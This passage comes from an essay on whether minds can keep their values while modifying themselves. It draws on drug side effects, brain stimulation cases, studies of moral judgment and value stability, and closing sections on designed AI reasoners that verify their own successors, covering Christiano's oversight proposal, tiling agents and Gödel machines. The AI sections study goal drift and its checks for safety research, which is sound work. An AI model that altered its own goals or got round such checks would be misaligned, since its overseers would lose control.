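Corvol's figures are higher because many patients have a disorder at some time but not on the day of a survey. They are also estimates, since few patients can have completed five years. Of the 306, 94 developed a disorder during follow-up. The American Academy of Neurology's *Half of Those on Parkinson's Drugs May Develop Impulse Control Problems* (2018), a press release about the study, says the rates may be too high because the participants were fairly young and younger patients are more prone to these disorders.

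None of these researchers assigned the drug at random, so patients who took it may have differed from those who didn't. Still, there are good reasons to think the drug is responsible. In Corvol's study, patients who took higher doses, or took the drug for longer, were more likely to develop a disorder. Of 30 affected patients who stopped taking it, half were free of the disorder within a year.

Levodopa, the other main treatment, turns into dopamine in the brain, but the abstract published with the study's data (Corvol, 2018) reports no strong link between levodopa and these disorders. A patient who knew only that both drugs make up for missing dopamine would expect the same side effects from both.

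The same dose can also affect people differently. *Dopamine agonist serum concentrations and impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease* (Staubo, Fuskevåg and colleagues, 2023) compared 19 patients who had these disorders with 27 who had no symptoms of them. Among those taking the agonist ropinirole, affected patients had on average about 50 per cent more of it in their blood six hours after a dose. They were taking larger doses, but people also differ in how much of a dose they absorb (from 36 to 57 per cent) and how fast they break it down. Among patients taking pramipexole, another agonist, there was no clear difference in blood levels, though the groups were small.

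The patient's history also matters. *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson's disease with impulse control disorders*, a Spanish study of 613 patients, found that those with impulse control disorders were more likely to have had previous impulse problems or an impulsive personality before Parkinson's.

A person whose motives have been altered may not regard the result as a problem. When Staubo and colleagues asked their 19 affected patients about this, two called the disorder serious, two called it bothersome, eight said it was a problem to some extent, and seven said it was not a problem at all. Those seven may have had mild cases, or they may have come to approve of the desires the drug gave them. Their questionnaire answers are consistent with either explanation. A patient who hates her gambling but can't stop is closer to functional breakdown, because her values still oppose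 what she does.

Other people don't always notice the change either. In *Evaluating impulse control disorders in people with Parkinson's disease* (2026), Staubo, Størset and colleagues asked 42 patients and their caregivers the same questions separately. Their answers agreed on average, but individual pairs often differed widely. Five patients scored above the threshold for a disorder, but only two of them did so by their caregivers' answers. In an earlier study of 64 patients, however, caregivers reported more trouble than the patients did. So altered people sometimes notice the change themselves, and a trusted observer can't be relied on to catch it.

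Deep brain stimulation, which delivers steady electrical pulses through implanted electrodes, can also affect how patients make decisions. In *Hold Your Horses*, Michael Frank and colleagues (2007) had Parkinson's patients learn which symbols were most likely to earn a reward and then choose between pairs of them. People normally slow down when both options look good, but patients with the stimulator switched on did not, and often sped up. Their medication did not have this effect, but it made them worse at learning from bad outcomes, which could also lead them to act rashly.

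In 2004, Albert Leentjens and colleagues described a Dutch patient with severe Parkinson's disease. Brain stimulation relieved his symptoms but made him manic, and he ran up large debts. Without it he was calm and competent but bedridden. While the stimulator was off, he decided to have it turned back on and live in a psychiatric hospital. He knew what the change would do to his mind and accepted it, much as the paperclip agent may accept a risk to its goal to get more paperclips.

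It is uncertain how often deep brain stimulation changes a patient's personality. Frédéric Gilbert and colleagues argued in *Deflating the "DBS causes personality changes" bubble* (2018) that ethicists had written a great deal on the subject from very little first-hand evidence. Stimulation may even reduce impulse problems, because patients can often take less dopamine medication afterwards.

Russell Portenoy and colleagues described the most extreme case in *Compulsive Thalamic Self-Stimulation* (1986). Doctors had implanted an electrode in a woman's thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, to treat chronic pain, and let her control the strength of the stimulation. She found that it produced erotic sensations, and in time she was using it all day, neglecting her family and her own hygiene. She developed an ulcer on the finger she used to turn the dial, and she tampered with the device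 to make it stronger. At times she begged her family to keep it from her, then soon demanded it back. She is the closest case in the medical literature to the woman with the control panel, although her dial wasn't labeled with the effect it turned out to have. But she is only one patient, and her doctors published the case because it was unusual.

All these patients had damaged brains or severe pain, and none of them set out to change their motives. Their doctors used imprecise tools, such as a drug that reaches every receptor of a certain type, and did not adjust other parts of the brain to compensate. A healthy person with precise tools and a good map of the brain might do better. But these changes were small compared with the ones the argument is about. Nobody became more intelligent or made ten alterations in a row, and doctors could usually lower the dose or turn off the current. The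 evidence makes it hard to believe that a person could adjust one system and count on her motives staying the same. It can't show how quickly the danger would grow over a series of upgrades, because nobody has tried one.

### Why evolution has not already made the change

Some proposed changes look so easy and useful that it is odd humans have not already evolved them. In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) ask anyone who proposes an enhancement to explain why this has not happened, a test they call the evolutionary optimality challenge. If there is no good explanation, the enhancement probably has a hidden drawback. They define an enhancement as a change that improves some part of the body beyond its normal healthy level or adds a new ability, so an enhancement may still be bad for the person who has it.

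As a teenager, Yudkowsky had proposed a similar rule in *Algernon's Law* (1996). He named it after Daniel Keyes's fictional mouse, whose surgically raised intelligence does not last. The law holds that "any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage". At the time he was enthusiastic about brain surgery and wanted to strengthen particular abilities by stimulating the emotional centres of children's brains. He expected the favoured ability to take neurons from other abilities, and admitted that there was basically no way to predict which ones would suffer.

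Drugs that improve memory by raising levels of acetylcholine, another chemical messenger, illustrate the test. If more acetylcholine improved memory without any drawback, one would expect brains to make more of it already. Perhaps the drug uses up some limited capacity, or makes people remember details they would be better off forgetting. The test can't show which, but it gives a reason to look for the drawback before taking the drug.

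*The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021), an updated version of the chapter, sorts the acceptable explanations into three groups.

- The trade-offs have changed. The brain makes up 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses about 20 per cent of its energy, and in newborns about 60 per cent. That was a serious expense when food was scarce. Babies' heads also had to fit through the birth canal, which matters less now that surgeons can perform caesareans. A treatment that made brains grow slightly larger before birth would therefore pass the test.
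- Evolution was unable to make the change. No animal could grow a titanium skeleton. Other improvements are out of reach because every small step towards them does harm. A smaller appendix, for example, seems to become infected more easily, so natural selection may be unable to shrink it away. Others take too long. A recessive mutation that raises fitness by 0.1 per cent needs about 9,200 generations to spread from 0.01 per cent of a population to half of it, or some 230,000 years if a generation lasts 25 years.
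- People want something that evolution does not favour. Contraception is the obvious example, since it defeats the purpose of sex as far as natural selection is concerned.

Yudkowsky allowed much the same exceptions in 1996. He added that engineers could combine several changes that are harmful separately but compensate for one another, a combination evolution would need ages to assemble. The AI he imagined in 2009 would upgrade a brain this way, but doing so requires knowledge of the brain that people lack.

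Reducing anxiety would be harder to justify under the test. A calmer mother would burn no more calories, and evolution could surely have produced one, since people already vary in how much they worry. The third explanation, that natural selection favoured something other than what we want, fits only in part. Selection favoured worry when it kept children alive, and the woman at the control panel wants her children alive too. She might reasonably argue that her surroundings are safer than the savannah, but that would justify only a small reduction in her anxiety.

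A reader of Yudkowsky's 2009 essay objected that the test, stated precisely, is true but weak, because it implies only that no easy change without serious side effects would have helped hunter-gatherers raise more children. Modern people live differently and want other things, so many enhancements could be exceptions. Bostrom and colleagues accept some of this, but sleep is one of their reasons for caution. Well-fed people could safely use stimulants such as modafinil to sleep less if sleep only saved energy, but it has other functions that scientists understand poorly, so nobody can say whether the trade-off has changed.

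A change can pass the test and still be unsafe. Even if there is an excellent reason why evolution never produced a particular drug, the drug may disturb parts of the brain unrelated to its purpose. Dopamine agonists illustrate the problem, although they are a therapy and not an enhancement. It is easy to explain why people did not evolve to take them, but that explanation would not help anyone predict that the drugs can cause compulsive gambling.

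### Robustness, plasticity and scale

Biologists have reason to doubt that living things are as delicate as Yudkowsky suggests. One of his readers cited Hiroaki Kitano's *Towards a Theory of Biological Robustness* (2007), which treats the ability to keep working despite disturbances as a basic property of living systems. Bodies regulate their own chemistry and have spare capacity, which is one reason so many people drink coffee every morning without harm.

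This robustness is of limited help to someone trying to upgrade a brain, because a system that corrects disturbances may also undo improvements, as the same reader pointed out. Regular coffee drinkers, for example, find that caffeine's effect weakens. Kitano argued that systems that evolved to withstand common disturbances can be very fragile when faced with unusual ones. Yudkowsky similarly holds that testing makes brains robust only against things that actually happened to them.

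Another reader pointed out that evolution tends to produce modular bodies. Surgeons can transplant a kidney, although kidneys did not evolve to be transplanted. A kidney is easy to move because it interacts with the rest of the body through a few blood vessels, one outlet and some hormones. The frontal lobes exchange signals with most of the brain, and a replacement would have to reproduce those exchanges. The nearest equivalents to a kidney are at the edges of the brain. A cochlear implant bypasses the damaged part of the ear and stimulates the hearing nerve, and many users learn to understand speech through it. This supports the plan Yudkowsky sketched in 1999 to add new modules without changing the insides of the old ones, but it does not help someone who wants to change her existing motives.

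The brain can also reorganise itself. Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect half of a child's brain to stop severe epilepsy, and many of these children go on to walk, talk and attend school. If a brain can adapt to that, it might adapt to a slightly larger frontal lobe, and a few years later to another small addition, as one of Yudkowsky's readers proposed. This is the strongest argument for cautious enhancement, and no experiment has ruled it out.

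Recovery from brain damage works best in children, takes years, and leaves lasting deficits. It also restores abilities such as speech. The patient practises these every day and can notice her mistakes. No comparable process corrects a change in what she cares about. If she comes to enjoy gambling, her brain may adapt by making her better at gambling instead of restoring her old preferences.

Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's main opponent in the 2008 debate, suggested avoiding the problem of balance by speeding up every part of the brain in the same proportion. Each part would then still receive the signals it is adapted to. Evolution could not build faster components, so the change also passes the evolutionary test. He thought enlarging every part in proportion was a good bet too, and that one could then try different relative sizes.

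Speeding up the whole brain uniformly is the stronger of the two proposals, because it leaves every internal relationship as it was. But the outside world would still run at its old pace. Another commenter noted that brains have no central clock and learn partly by linking events that occur within a certain interval. At double speed, a flash and a bang one second apart would feel two seconds apart, and the brain might no longer connect them. Nobody could speed up living tissue evenly, so the proposal is about brain emulations.

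A brain is hard to enlarge evenly. Suppose a surgeon could double the number of neurons in every region. If each neuron keeps the same number of connections, it connects to half the share of the brain's neurons that it did before. If it keeps the same share, the total number of connections quadruples. A brain of the same shape and twice the volume is also about 26 per cent wider, so signals take longer to cross it unless the fibres conduct faster.

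The human brain grew quickly by evolutionary standards, so Bostrom and colleagues suggest that fairly simple genetic mechanisms must control its size. They also cite an estimate that selection for heavier brains was extremely weak in any one generation, which would have given the other parts time to adjust. Healthy adults today differ considerably in brain size, so some variation is tolerable. But those brains grew over a whole childhood, with every part developing alongside the others, which would not happen if an adult enlarged her brain.

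## Why human values shift when people examine them

People with healthy brains also come to want different things, sometimes because of what happens to them and sometimes because they have thought about what they want. Even if the woman with the control panel had a complete map of her brain and never turned the wrong dial, she would still have to decide which settings she preferred, and thinking about that could change her answer.

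A person examining her values has only her feelings, habits and principles to go by, and these may shift while she consults them. The paperclip agent doesn't have this difficulty, because its utility function stays fixed while it deliberates.

### How human wanting departs from a utility function

Decision theory separates an agent's utility function from its expected utilities, which measure how well each action is likely to serve that function. In the standard theory, new facts change only the expected utilities. If an agent learns that the shop has run out of orange juice, driving there loses its expected utility, but the agent likes orange juice as much as before.

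People don't strictly separate what they value as a means from what they value as an end. *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder* gives the example of someone who drives to the same supermarket a hundred times, at first only to buy groceries, and grows fond of the route. If she moves to another city, she may miss the drive because she has come to value it for itself. This may happen because the brain merges several kinds of value into one feeling that a thing is worth having.

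Something a person first wanted only as a means can become an end, which makes it hard to know which motives can be removed without loss. Suppose a man took up running to lose weight, and a new drug will keep him slim without it. If running is still only a means, he can delete his wish to run and lose nothing, but if he has come to love it, he would be deleting one of his ends. He can't find out which is true by remembering why he started.

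People also come to care about things they were once indifferent to. The supplement mentions people who at first saw no reason to care about slavery, because it didn't affect them or their own group, and later decided that it mattered. Others have changed their principles for good after a story or a film. The supplement argues that what people actually do is messier than decision theory's descriptions of it. One could describe these changes as learning, in which the person had a fixed utility function all along but was unsure what it contained, much as somebody may think she likes orange juice until she tries a few more brands. The supplement grants that decision theory can represent this kind of uncertainty, as well as preferences about how one's preferences should change.

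One way to tell whether people are discovering values they already had or changing them is to vary the order in which they meet the arguments. A perfectly rational learner who receives the same evidence in a different order ends up with the same beliefs, unless the order is itself informative. If people were only discovering their existing values, the argument they met first should not affect the values they end up with.

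### Preferences about preferences

People also have wishes about their own wishes, and the former can conflict with the latter. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, examines a popular theory that a person should value whatever she would value under better conditions, such as knowing all the relevant facts and having thought everything through. One of his cases is a woman who wants her co-worker to fail and suffer, but wishes she didn't. Most people would side with the second desire, but it is still only one of her desires, and Carlsmith asks why it should win merely because it is about the first.

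A person's belief that a feeling is bad sometimes clearly shouldn't override the feeling. A boy who has been taught that pity is weakness may wish he could stop pitying people. Because he can't, his pity keeps influencing him, and he may eventually decide that his teachers were wrong. If he could edit his feelings directly, he could remove his pity before it changed his mind.

Human values aren't stored in a separate part of the mind, so nobody can hold a person's values fixed while improving everything else about her. A machine with an explicit goal avoids this problem. Carlsmith imagines a paperclip robot whose utility function sits in a particular slot. Its makers could greatly increase its knowledge and intelligence, then check the slot to see that the goal is still there.

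Asking what a wiser version of herself would want doesn't resolve the difficulty, because the answer depends on how she becomes wiser. She could choose the method by her present preferences, but those may be confused or mistaken. If she instead chooses the method her wiser self would recommend, she is reasoning in a circle, like a club that tries to choose its voting system by holding a vote under the best system.

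Carlsmith describes a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who hears about the book may regard it as brainwashing. If she reads it, she will think that it opened her eyes, but her approval afterwards would prove little.

Carlsmith thinks different ways of reflecting might lead to the same values, and that even if they don't, the resulting values may agree about a great deal. He doubts that any plausible wiser version of himself would take up torturing cats. But he also thinks there may be no single set of "true" values to discover, and that people partly create their values by choosing among the possibilities. If he is right, a person who wants to preserve her values through a self-modification may not yet have a complete set to preserve.

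### The same two conflicts in a different order

The order in which a person's values conflict can affect how those values change. Suppose Maria cares about honesty, loyalty to her family and fairness to strangers, with strengths of 12, 8 and 6. When two of these values conflict, she acts on the stronger one. She then justifies the decision to herself, which halves the strength of the value she overrode.

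A woman's brother asks her to lie to the police for him, so she must choose between honesty and loyalty. Her nephew asks her for a job that a stranger is better qualified for, so she must choose between loyalty and fairness.

| | Honesty | Loyalty | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 12 | 8 | 6 |
| After the brother's request, then the nephew's | 12 | 2 | 6 |
| After the nephew's request, then the brother's | 12 | 4 | 3 |

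If her brother asks her to lie before her nephew asks for the job, she refuses because honesty is stronger than loyalty, and loyalty falls from 8 to 4. Loyalty is now weaker than fairness, which is at 6, so the stranger gets the job and loyalty falls to 2. If her nephew asks first, loyalty is still stronger than fairness, so he gets the job and fairness falls to 3. When her brother then asks her to lie, she refuses and loyalty falls to 4, which is still higher than fairness.

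The two Marias began with the same values, faced the same two conflicts and correctly followed the same rule, which was to halve the value that lost each conflict. Yet the first will always hire the best applicant, while the second will hire her relatives and be honest about it. If the rule had been to abandon each losing value, the first Maria would have kept honesty and fairness, and the second would have kept only honesty.

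An agent with a fixed utility function would refuse to lie and would hire the nephew whichever request came first, and the strengths would stay at 12, 8 and 6. The order matters to Maria only because making a decision changes how much she cares.

A person can finish examining her values without having done it well. Philosophers use the term "reflective equilibrium" for the state she reaches when her general principles and her judgments about particular cases fit together and she no longer feels any urge to revise either. *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* points out that she then judges whether the process is complete only by her finished morality, not by the values she started with.

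When people examine their values, mistakes tend to end the process too soon. Someone who wants to preserve traditional cultures, and also wants individuals to be free to leave them, has to work out a difficult balance. If she mistakenly drops one of the two aims, the difficulty disappears. Her position is now consistent, so she stops examining it and is unlikely to recover the value she dropped.

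Readers of the post discussed whether a rule could prevent this, for example by requiring that a person's morality never become simpler. One replied that simplicity and consistency are hard to separate. Someone with one set of moral rules for people of one race and another for everyone else would simplify their morality by adopting a single set, and few would call that a loss.

The online supplement suggests that this kind of accident can shape real lives. It describes several acquaintances who trace their personal philosophy to one thought on a particular day when they were about six, and who doubt that they would have had the same thought, with the same effect, a few days later. These are only recollections of early childhood, and people are often wrong about what influenced them. Experiments give better evidence of how easily order and accident affect moral opinions.

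### Trolley problems in two orders

In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave moral puzzles to 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. The puzzles were versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless somebody intervenes.

- In Switch, she can divert the boxcar onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one person.
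- In Push, she can stop it by pushing a hiker with a heavy backpack in front of it.
- In Drop, she can pull a lever that drops a person into its path.

Everyone saw Switch and either Push or Drop, in random order, and rated each action from extremely good to extremely bad. Most people think pushing the hiker is worse than flipping the switch. But people who saw Switch second judged it more harshly than those who saw it first, and were more likely to give both cases the same rating.

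| Who rated which cases | Same rating for both when Switch came first | Same rating for both when Switch came second |
|---|---|---|
| All participants, Push and Switch | 24% | 45% |
| All participants, Drop and Switch | 46% | 70% |
| Philosophy professors specialising in ethics, either pair | 26% | 56% |
| All other philosophers, either pair | 42% | 52% |

The specialists seem to have done worse than their colleagues, but there were only 99 of them in this comparison, and the difference could be due to chance. The researchers found no group of philosophers that did better. Those who said they already had a stable opinion about the trolley problem and those who claimed expertise on it were just as susceptible as the rest.

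Thinking harder didn't help either. Half of the participants had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering each question and were told to consider arguments on both sides and how they would respond to other versions of the case. They took about twice as long as the others, but the order of the cases affected them just as much.

Wording had an even larger effect than order. The researchers also asked participants to choose between a programme with a guaranteed result and a gamble with the same average result. Among philosophers, 79 per cent chose the gamble when the descriptions said how many people would die, but only 32 per cent did when equivalent descriptions said how many would be saved.

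It is less clear whether such accidents affect a person's principles. An earlier study, *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012), found that the order of the cases substantially influenced which general principles philosophers later endorsed. Of the philosophers who saw Switch first, 62 per cent endorsed the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means to an end than as a side effect. Of those who saw Push first, 46 per cent did. This effect disappeared in the later, larger study, where the figures were 59 and 62 per cent.

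Trolley problems are also famous because they are hard. Presumably almost everyone in these studies thought that killing is bad and saving lives is good, whichever case came first. The order changed how they weighed one against the other when the two conflicted. No one thinks that reading two short puzzles permanently changes a philosopher's ethics. But if she could rewrite her own motives, and did so that afternoon based on her verdict, she would make permanent an effect of which puzzle she happened to read first.

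### Arguing for the opposite view

Some people don't notice when their moral opinions have been reversed. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people walking through a park to fill in a survey on a clipboard. Half rated general moral principles, and the rest rated statements about current issues, such as whether governments should be allowed to monitor e-mail and internet traffic to fight crime and terrorism.

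The researchers had rigged the clipboard to reverse some of the participants' answers. They had lightly glued a slip of paper printed with several statements over part of the first page. When a participant folded the page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck there and exposed statements with the opposite meaning. The ratings stayed the same, so someone who had strongly agreed that governments should be forbidden to monitor e-mail now appeared to have strongly agreed that they should be permitted to. An experimenter then asked participants to read out and explain three of their answers, two of which had been reversed.

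Participants corrected slightly under half of the reversed answers, usually by saying they must have misread the question.

- 69 per cent of participants accepted at least one reversed answer.
- 53 per cent argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once, according to three raters who read transcripts without knowing what the participants had first answered.
- People noticed more often when they had given an extreme rating, but they still missed 31 per cent of the reversals of answers at the very ends of the scale.
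- People who described their moral opinions as strong were no better at noticing.

Hall and his colleagues considered several explanations. Many participants may have had no real opinion, though the issues were prominent in Swedish public debate at the time, or the rating scale may have failed to capture what they thought. The researchers also suggested that the results could reflect a healthy openness on complicated questions. Participants may also have trusted the form, since people rarely have reason to doubt one they filled in a few minutes earlier.

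The participants learned about the trick straight away, so this experiment couldn't show whether their opinions had really changed. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) delayed the explanation in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*. They had 140 people rate 12 political proposals on a tablet, which then moved two of the ratings across the midpoint of the scale. One group only had to confirm the ratings, while the other also had to give reasons for them. Everyone rated the same proposals again a few minutes later and about a week later.

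Again, participants corrected only about half of the false ratings. Both groups' later opinions shifted towards the false ratings, and the shift was still there after a week. The shift was considerably larger in the group that had given reasons. A second experiment with 232 people had the same result. Participants with better analytical skills corrected more of the false ratings, but those who were more involved in politics did not.

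This gives some support to the assumption behind Maria's story, that justifying a decision changes how much a person cares about what was at stake. But the proposals concerned matters such as free homework help for schoolchildren, and shifting someone's opinion on that for a week is a much smaller change than making her stop loving her children.

### How well people foresee their own changes

A person planning to modify herself would do better if she knew how much she was likely to change anyway. In *The End of History Illusion*, Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson (2013) studied more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. They asked some participants how much their personality, values and tastes had changed in the past ten years, and others how much they expected these to change in the next ten. At every age, people expected to change less than people ten years older remembered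 having changed.

The result is weaker evidence against fixing one's values in place than it seems, because the study compared some people's predictions with other people's memories, and memory may exaggerate change. For personality, the researchers checked the memories against an American study that had measured the same people about ten years apart, and the amounts of change were similar. They had no such check for values.

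There is also a statistical problem. Suppose a woman knows that her interest in tradition will move by one point on a scale over the next ten years, but not in which direction. Her best single prediction is that it will stay the same. If a thousand people reason as she does, their average predicted change will be zero and their average actual change will be one point in either direction, even though they all know how much they will change.

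Another part of the study avoids this objection. On average, participants would pay 129 dollars to see their current favourite band in ten years, but only 80 dollars to see the band that was their favourite ten years ago perform now. Someone who was merely unsure how her tastes would change should not pay extra for the future concert. But participants might also have offered less for the old band because they thought it was past its best or had already seen it several times. It is reasonable to conclude that people somewhat underestimate how much they will change, but not that they are unaware they will change.

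People may also be wary of altering the traits they care about most. In four studies reported in *Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals*, Jason Riis, Joseph Simmons and Geoffrey Goodwin (2008) asked healthy young people which abilities they would be willing to improve with a drug. The participants were much more reluctant to enhance traits they saw as fundamental to who they were, such as ease with other people, than traits such as memory.

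If people with a control panel felt the same way, they would start with memory and leave their affections alone. That would protect them somewhat, though not against side effects like those of dopamine agonists. The reluctance also depended on how the researchers described the drug. When an advertisement said it would enable people to be who they really were, rather than improve them, participants became more interested in changing fundamental traits and no longer preferred to change the less fundamental ones.

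### Evidence that people stay the same

Outside the laboratory, people's values are surprisingly consistent. Psychologists usually measure this by giving the same group the same questionnaire years apart and calculating a correlation, which is 1 if everyone keeps the same rank and 0 if the first ranking doesn't help predict the second.

Brent Roberts and Wendy DelVecchio (2000) combined 152 longitudinal studies in *The Rank-Order Consistency of Personality Traits From Childhood to Old Age*. Over intervals of about seven years, the correlation between people's earlier and later scores rose from 0.31 in childhood to 0.54 in the college years, 0.64 at around age 30, and 0.74 between the ages of 50 and 70. A correlation of 0.74 means roughly that a person who scored higher than another the first time would do so again about three times out of four. Questionnaires are imprecise, so the true consistency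 is probably higher.

Wiebke Bleidorn and colleagues (2022) repeated the exercise with much more data in *Personality Stability and Change*. Their analysis of consistency covered 189 studies and nearly 180,000 people. They agreed that consistency rises through early life, but found little further increase after about age 25. Average scores also changed with age. For example, people became noticeably more emotionally stable over their lives.

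Personality isn't the same as values, since a shy man and an outgoing one may care about the same things. Researchers who study values often use the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list, which includes security, power, tradition and concern for people one is close to. For *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood* (2016), Taciano Milfont, Petar Milojev and Chris Sibley followed nearly 4,000 New Zealanders for three years and found that people mostly kept their positions relative to one another on these values.

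When people's values change, they tend to change in a pattern. In *The Structure of Intraindividual Value Change* (2009), Anat Bardi and colleagues examined four groups of people over time. When one value became more important to someone, compatible values tended to rise slightly and conflicting values tended to fall. Values changed more in people who had been through more life-changing events. Human values seem to have a structure that persists through considerable change, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a single clever argument could make them collapse.

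Political loyalties can last even longer. Strandberg and colleagues cite research in which people's party affiliation stayed the same over almost four decades, and only a minority of their individual attitudes fluctuated. They also recall that in 2016 researchers found that a ten-minute doorstep conversation could change people's attitudes to transgender people. The finding caused excitement because political scientists expect such attitudes to resist persuasion.

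The laboratory and long-term results are compatible. A person may answer a trolley problem differently on Monday and Friday, yet care about other people's lives and vote for the same party for forty years. The experiments mostly found instability in how people apply their values to difficult or unfamiliar cases, and did not find that the values themselves were unstable.

Still, the questionnaires can miss important changes. They cover very general values, and a man who rates helping others as extremely important at 20 and again at 60 may have changed his mind about who counts as "others". A correlation also measures only people's positions relative to one another. If everyone in a country becomes less devoted to tradition by the same amount, the correlation between their earlier and later scores is still 1.

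### Choosing an experience that will change one's preferences

People choose many of the events that change their values, such as emigrating, taking religious vows or having a child. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some of these choices can't be made by weighing the outcomes in the ordinary way. The person can't know what the experience will be like until she has it, so she can't assign it a value. It will also change her preferences, so it is unclear whether her current or future preferences should decide.

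In one of Paul's examples, a person is offered the chance to become a vampire. All her friends have accepted, and they say that life as a vampire is wonderful and that she can't possibly understand it as a human. Their testimony has some value, but they would probably say this whether or not the change was good for the people they used to be. Paul suggests that in such cases a person can instead choose by asking whether she wants to discover what her new life and preferences will be like.

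In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew replies that an extended version of ordinary decision theory can handle such choices. He treats the unknown value of an experience like any other uncertainty, which a person can reduce by learning how similar people found the experience. To deal with changing preferences, he proposes that she take a weighted average of the scores her past, present and future selves would give each life.

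Suppose a woman now scores a life without children at 60 and a life with them at 40. If she has a child, her later self will score life with children at 90. If she remains childless, her scores will stay the same. Let w be the weight she gives to her later self, and assume that the two selves' scores share a scale. The childless life then scores 60, and life as a parent scores 40(1 − w) + 90w. She should have the child if w is above 0.4.

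With w at 0, she judges the future only by her present preferences, like Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent, and with w at 1, she reasons like their hedonistic agent. Most people are probably somewhere in between, which is sensible enough in ordinary life because nobody can make herself love things at will. Self-modification removes that limit. Suppose a setting on the control panel would make the woman blissfully content to count blades of grass. She gives that life a score of 0 now but would give it 100 afterwards, so with any w above 0.6 she would choose it over her present life.

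She could avoid this by giving less weight to future selves who have little in common with her. But she would then need to know which of her present concerns a future self must share to count, which is nearly the question she was hoping to answer.

### When a passing conclusion becomes permanent

The long-term studies followed people who could not directly edit their own minds. Someone who decides one night that loyalty is foolish is usually still loyal the next day. Her habits, her friends and the difficulty of changing her life all help to keep her as she was. These obstacles may account for part of the stability that psychologists measure, and no study has followed people without them.

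Suppose a woman values loyalty but, on one day in a thousand, becomes convinced that she would be better off without it. If the conviction always passes, she will be loyal for the rest of her life, and she will almost always endorse loyalty on a questionnaire. Now suppose she can remove her loyalty permanently, and does so the first time she is convinced. If each day's chance is independent, the probability that her loyalty survives ten years is 0.999^3650, or less than 3 per cent, even though she is no more likely to become convinced on any given day than before.

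Requiring her to remain convinced for two days in a row before the panel responds would make her loyalty far more likely to last. If the days are independent, it has a better than 99 per cent chance of lasting the ten years. But real convictions carry over from one day to the next. Depression can last for months, as can enthusiasm for a new philosophy, and the reader of Carlsmith's novel may stay an egoist for good. A waiting period also doesn't stop a change that she approves on every good day, such as a small reduction in anxiety, even if it leaves her slightly less inclined to wait before the next change.

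## How a designed reasoner could check its successors

A waiting period can stop the woman at the control panel from acting on a passing mood, but she still won't know whether the change she has settled on will do what she expects. The makers of a designed reasoner could build it so that it can find this out before it makes a change.

- The goal is readable. It sits in a known place, in a form that the program can compare before and after a change.
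- The parts are separable. The program can replace its planner without touching its goal, and the planner affects everything else only through a defined interface.
- The program can copy itself exactly, change the copy, and test it while the original keeps running.
- It can keep a backup and restore it if a change turns out badly.
- It can sometimes prove that new code has a certain property for every possible input, including inputs that nobody has tried.

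A brain emulation would share some of these advantages. It could copy itself and keep backups, as Yudkowsky planned to do in 1999 if he ever became an upload. It could also use proofs to check changes to the software that simulates its neurons. If a faster routine provably calculates the same firing patterns as the old one, installing it won't affect the emulation's values. But a proof needs an exact statement of what a change must preserve. If an emulated woman wants to turn down her anxiety, nobody can state in terms of neurons that she must still love her children afterwards. The contrast between human minds and designed reasoners therefore depends mostly on the designed reasoner's readable goals and separable parts, without which few such statements could be written.

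Separating the parts may be harder than it sounds. One reader of Yudkowsky's work sketched an AI with a fixed thinking routine, a fixed decision routine that contains the goal, and changeable beliefs. But he noticed that the goal makes sense only given certain beliefs, so changing those beliefs can alter what the goal means even if nobody edits it.

A program whose goal has changed has no reason to restore its old self from a backup, so the decision has to rest with a person or system that still has the old goal, such as the unmodified original. In *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano suggests that earlier versions of a system could watch their successors at work and check that each change does what it should.

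### How reliable each change must be

Small risks compound over a long series of changes. In the table, p is again the chance that any one change spoils the goal, independent of the other changes, so the goal survives n changes with probability (1 − p)^n.

| Number of changes | Chance that the goal survives if p is 1 in 1,000 | p needed for a 90 per cent chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | about 1 in 100 |
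| 1,000 | 37% | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 billion | effectively zero | about 1 in 10 billion |

Testing can show that a change is reliable enough for a series of ten changes. To be 95 per cent confident that a failure rate is below 1 in 100, a tester needs about 300 trials without a failure. For a rate below 1 in 10 billion, the tester needs about 30 billion, and has to repeat them for every new change. The trials must also resemble the situations that the successor will meet.

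Yudkowsky argued in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (2013) that proof avoids this problem because its errors are not independent. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that an agent's axioms are false or its proof checker is faulty. If the axioms and the checker are sound, every change the agent proves safe is safe. The risk from this source is therefore at most 1 per cent, whether the agent makes one change or a billion. Random hardware faults would still add a little risk with each change, although engineers can reduce it by running each calculation on several processors and comparing the results.

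He wanted proofs only for changes that could cause a catastrophe, such as edits to code that affects how the AI represents or interprets its goals, and he expected these changes to matter most in the early stages. The edits happen inside a computer chip, which behaves so predictably that a proof about it can be nearly as reliable as a proof in mathematics.

### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) introduces the best-known design for a machine that changes itself only on the basis of proof. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, whose work on statements that refer to themselves inspired it. The machine starts with two programs, one that deals with the outside world and may be ordinary, and another that searches for proofs about the machine itself.

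The proof searcher works from axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's initial code, whatever its makers know about the environment, and the utility function, which accounts for the time the search takes. It can extend a proof only through six instructions, none of which can add a false step if the axioms are true. The searcher tries possible rewrites and proofs until it proves that making a particular rewrite now has higher utility than leaving the code as it is. The machine then makes that rewrite, which may replace any part of its code, including the proof searcher.

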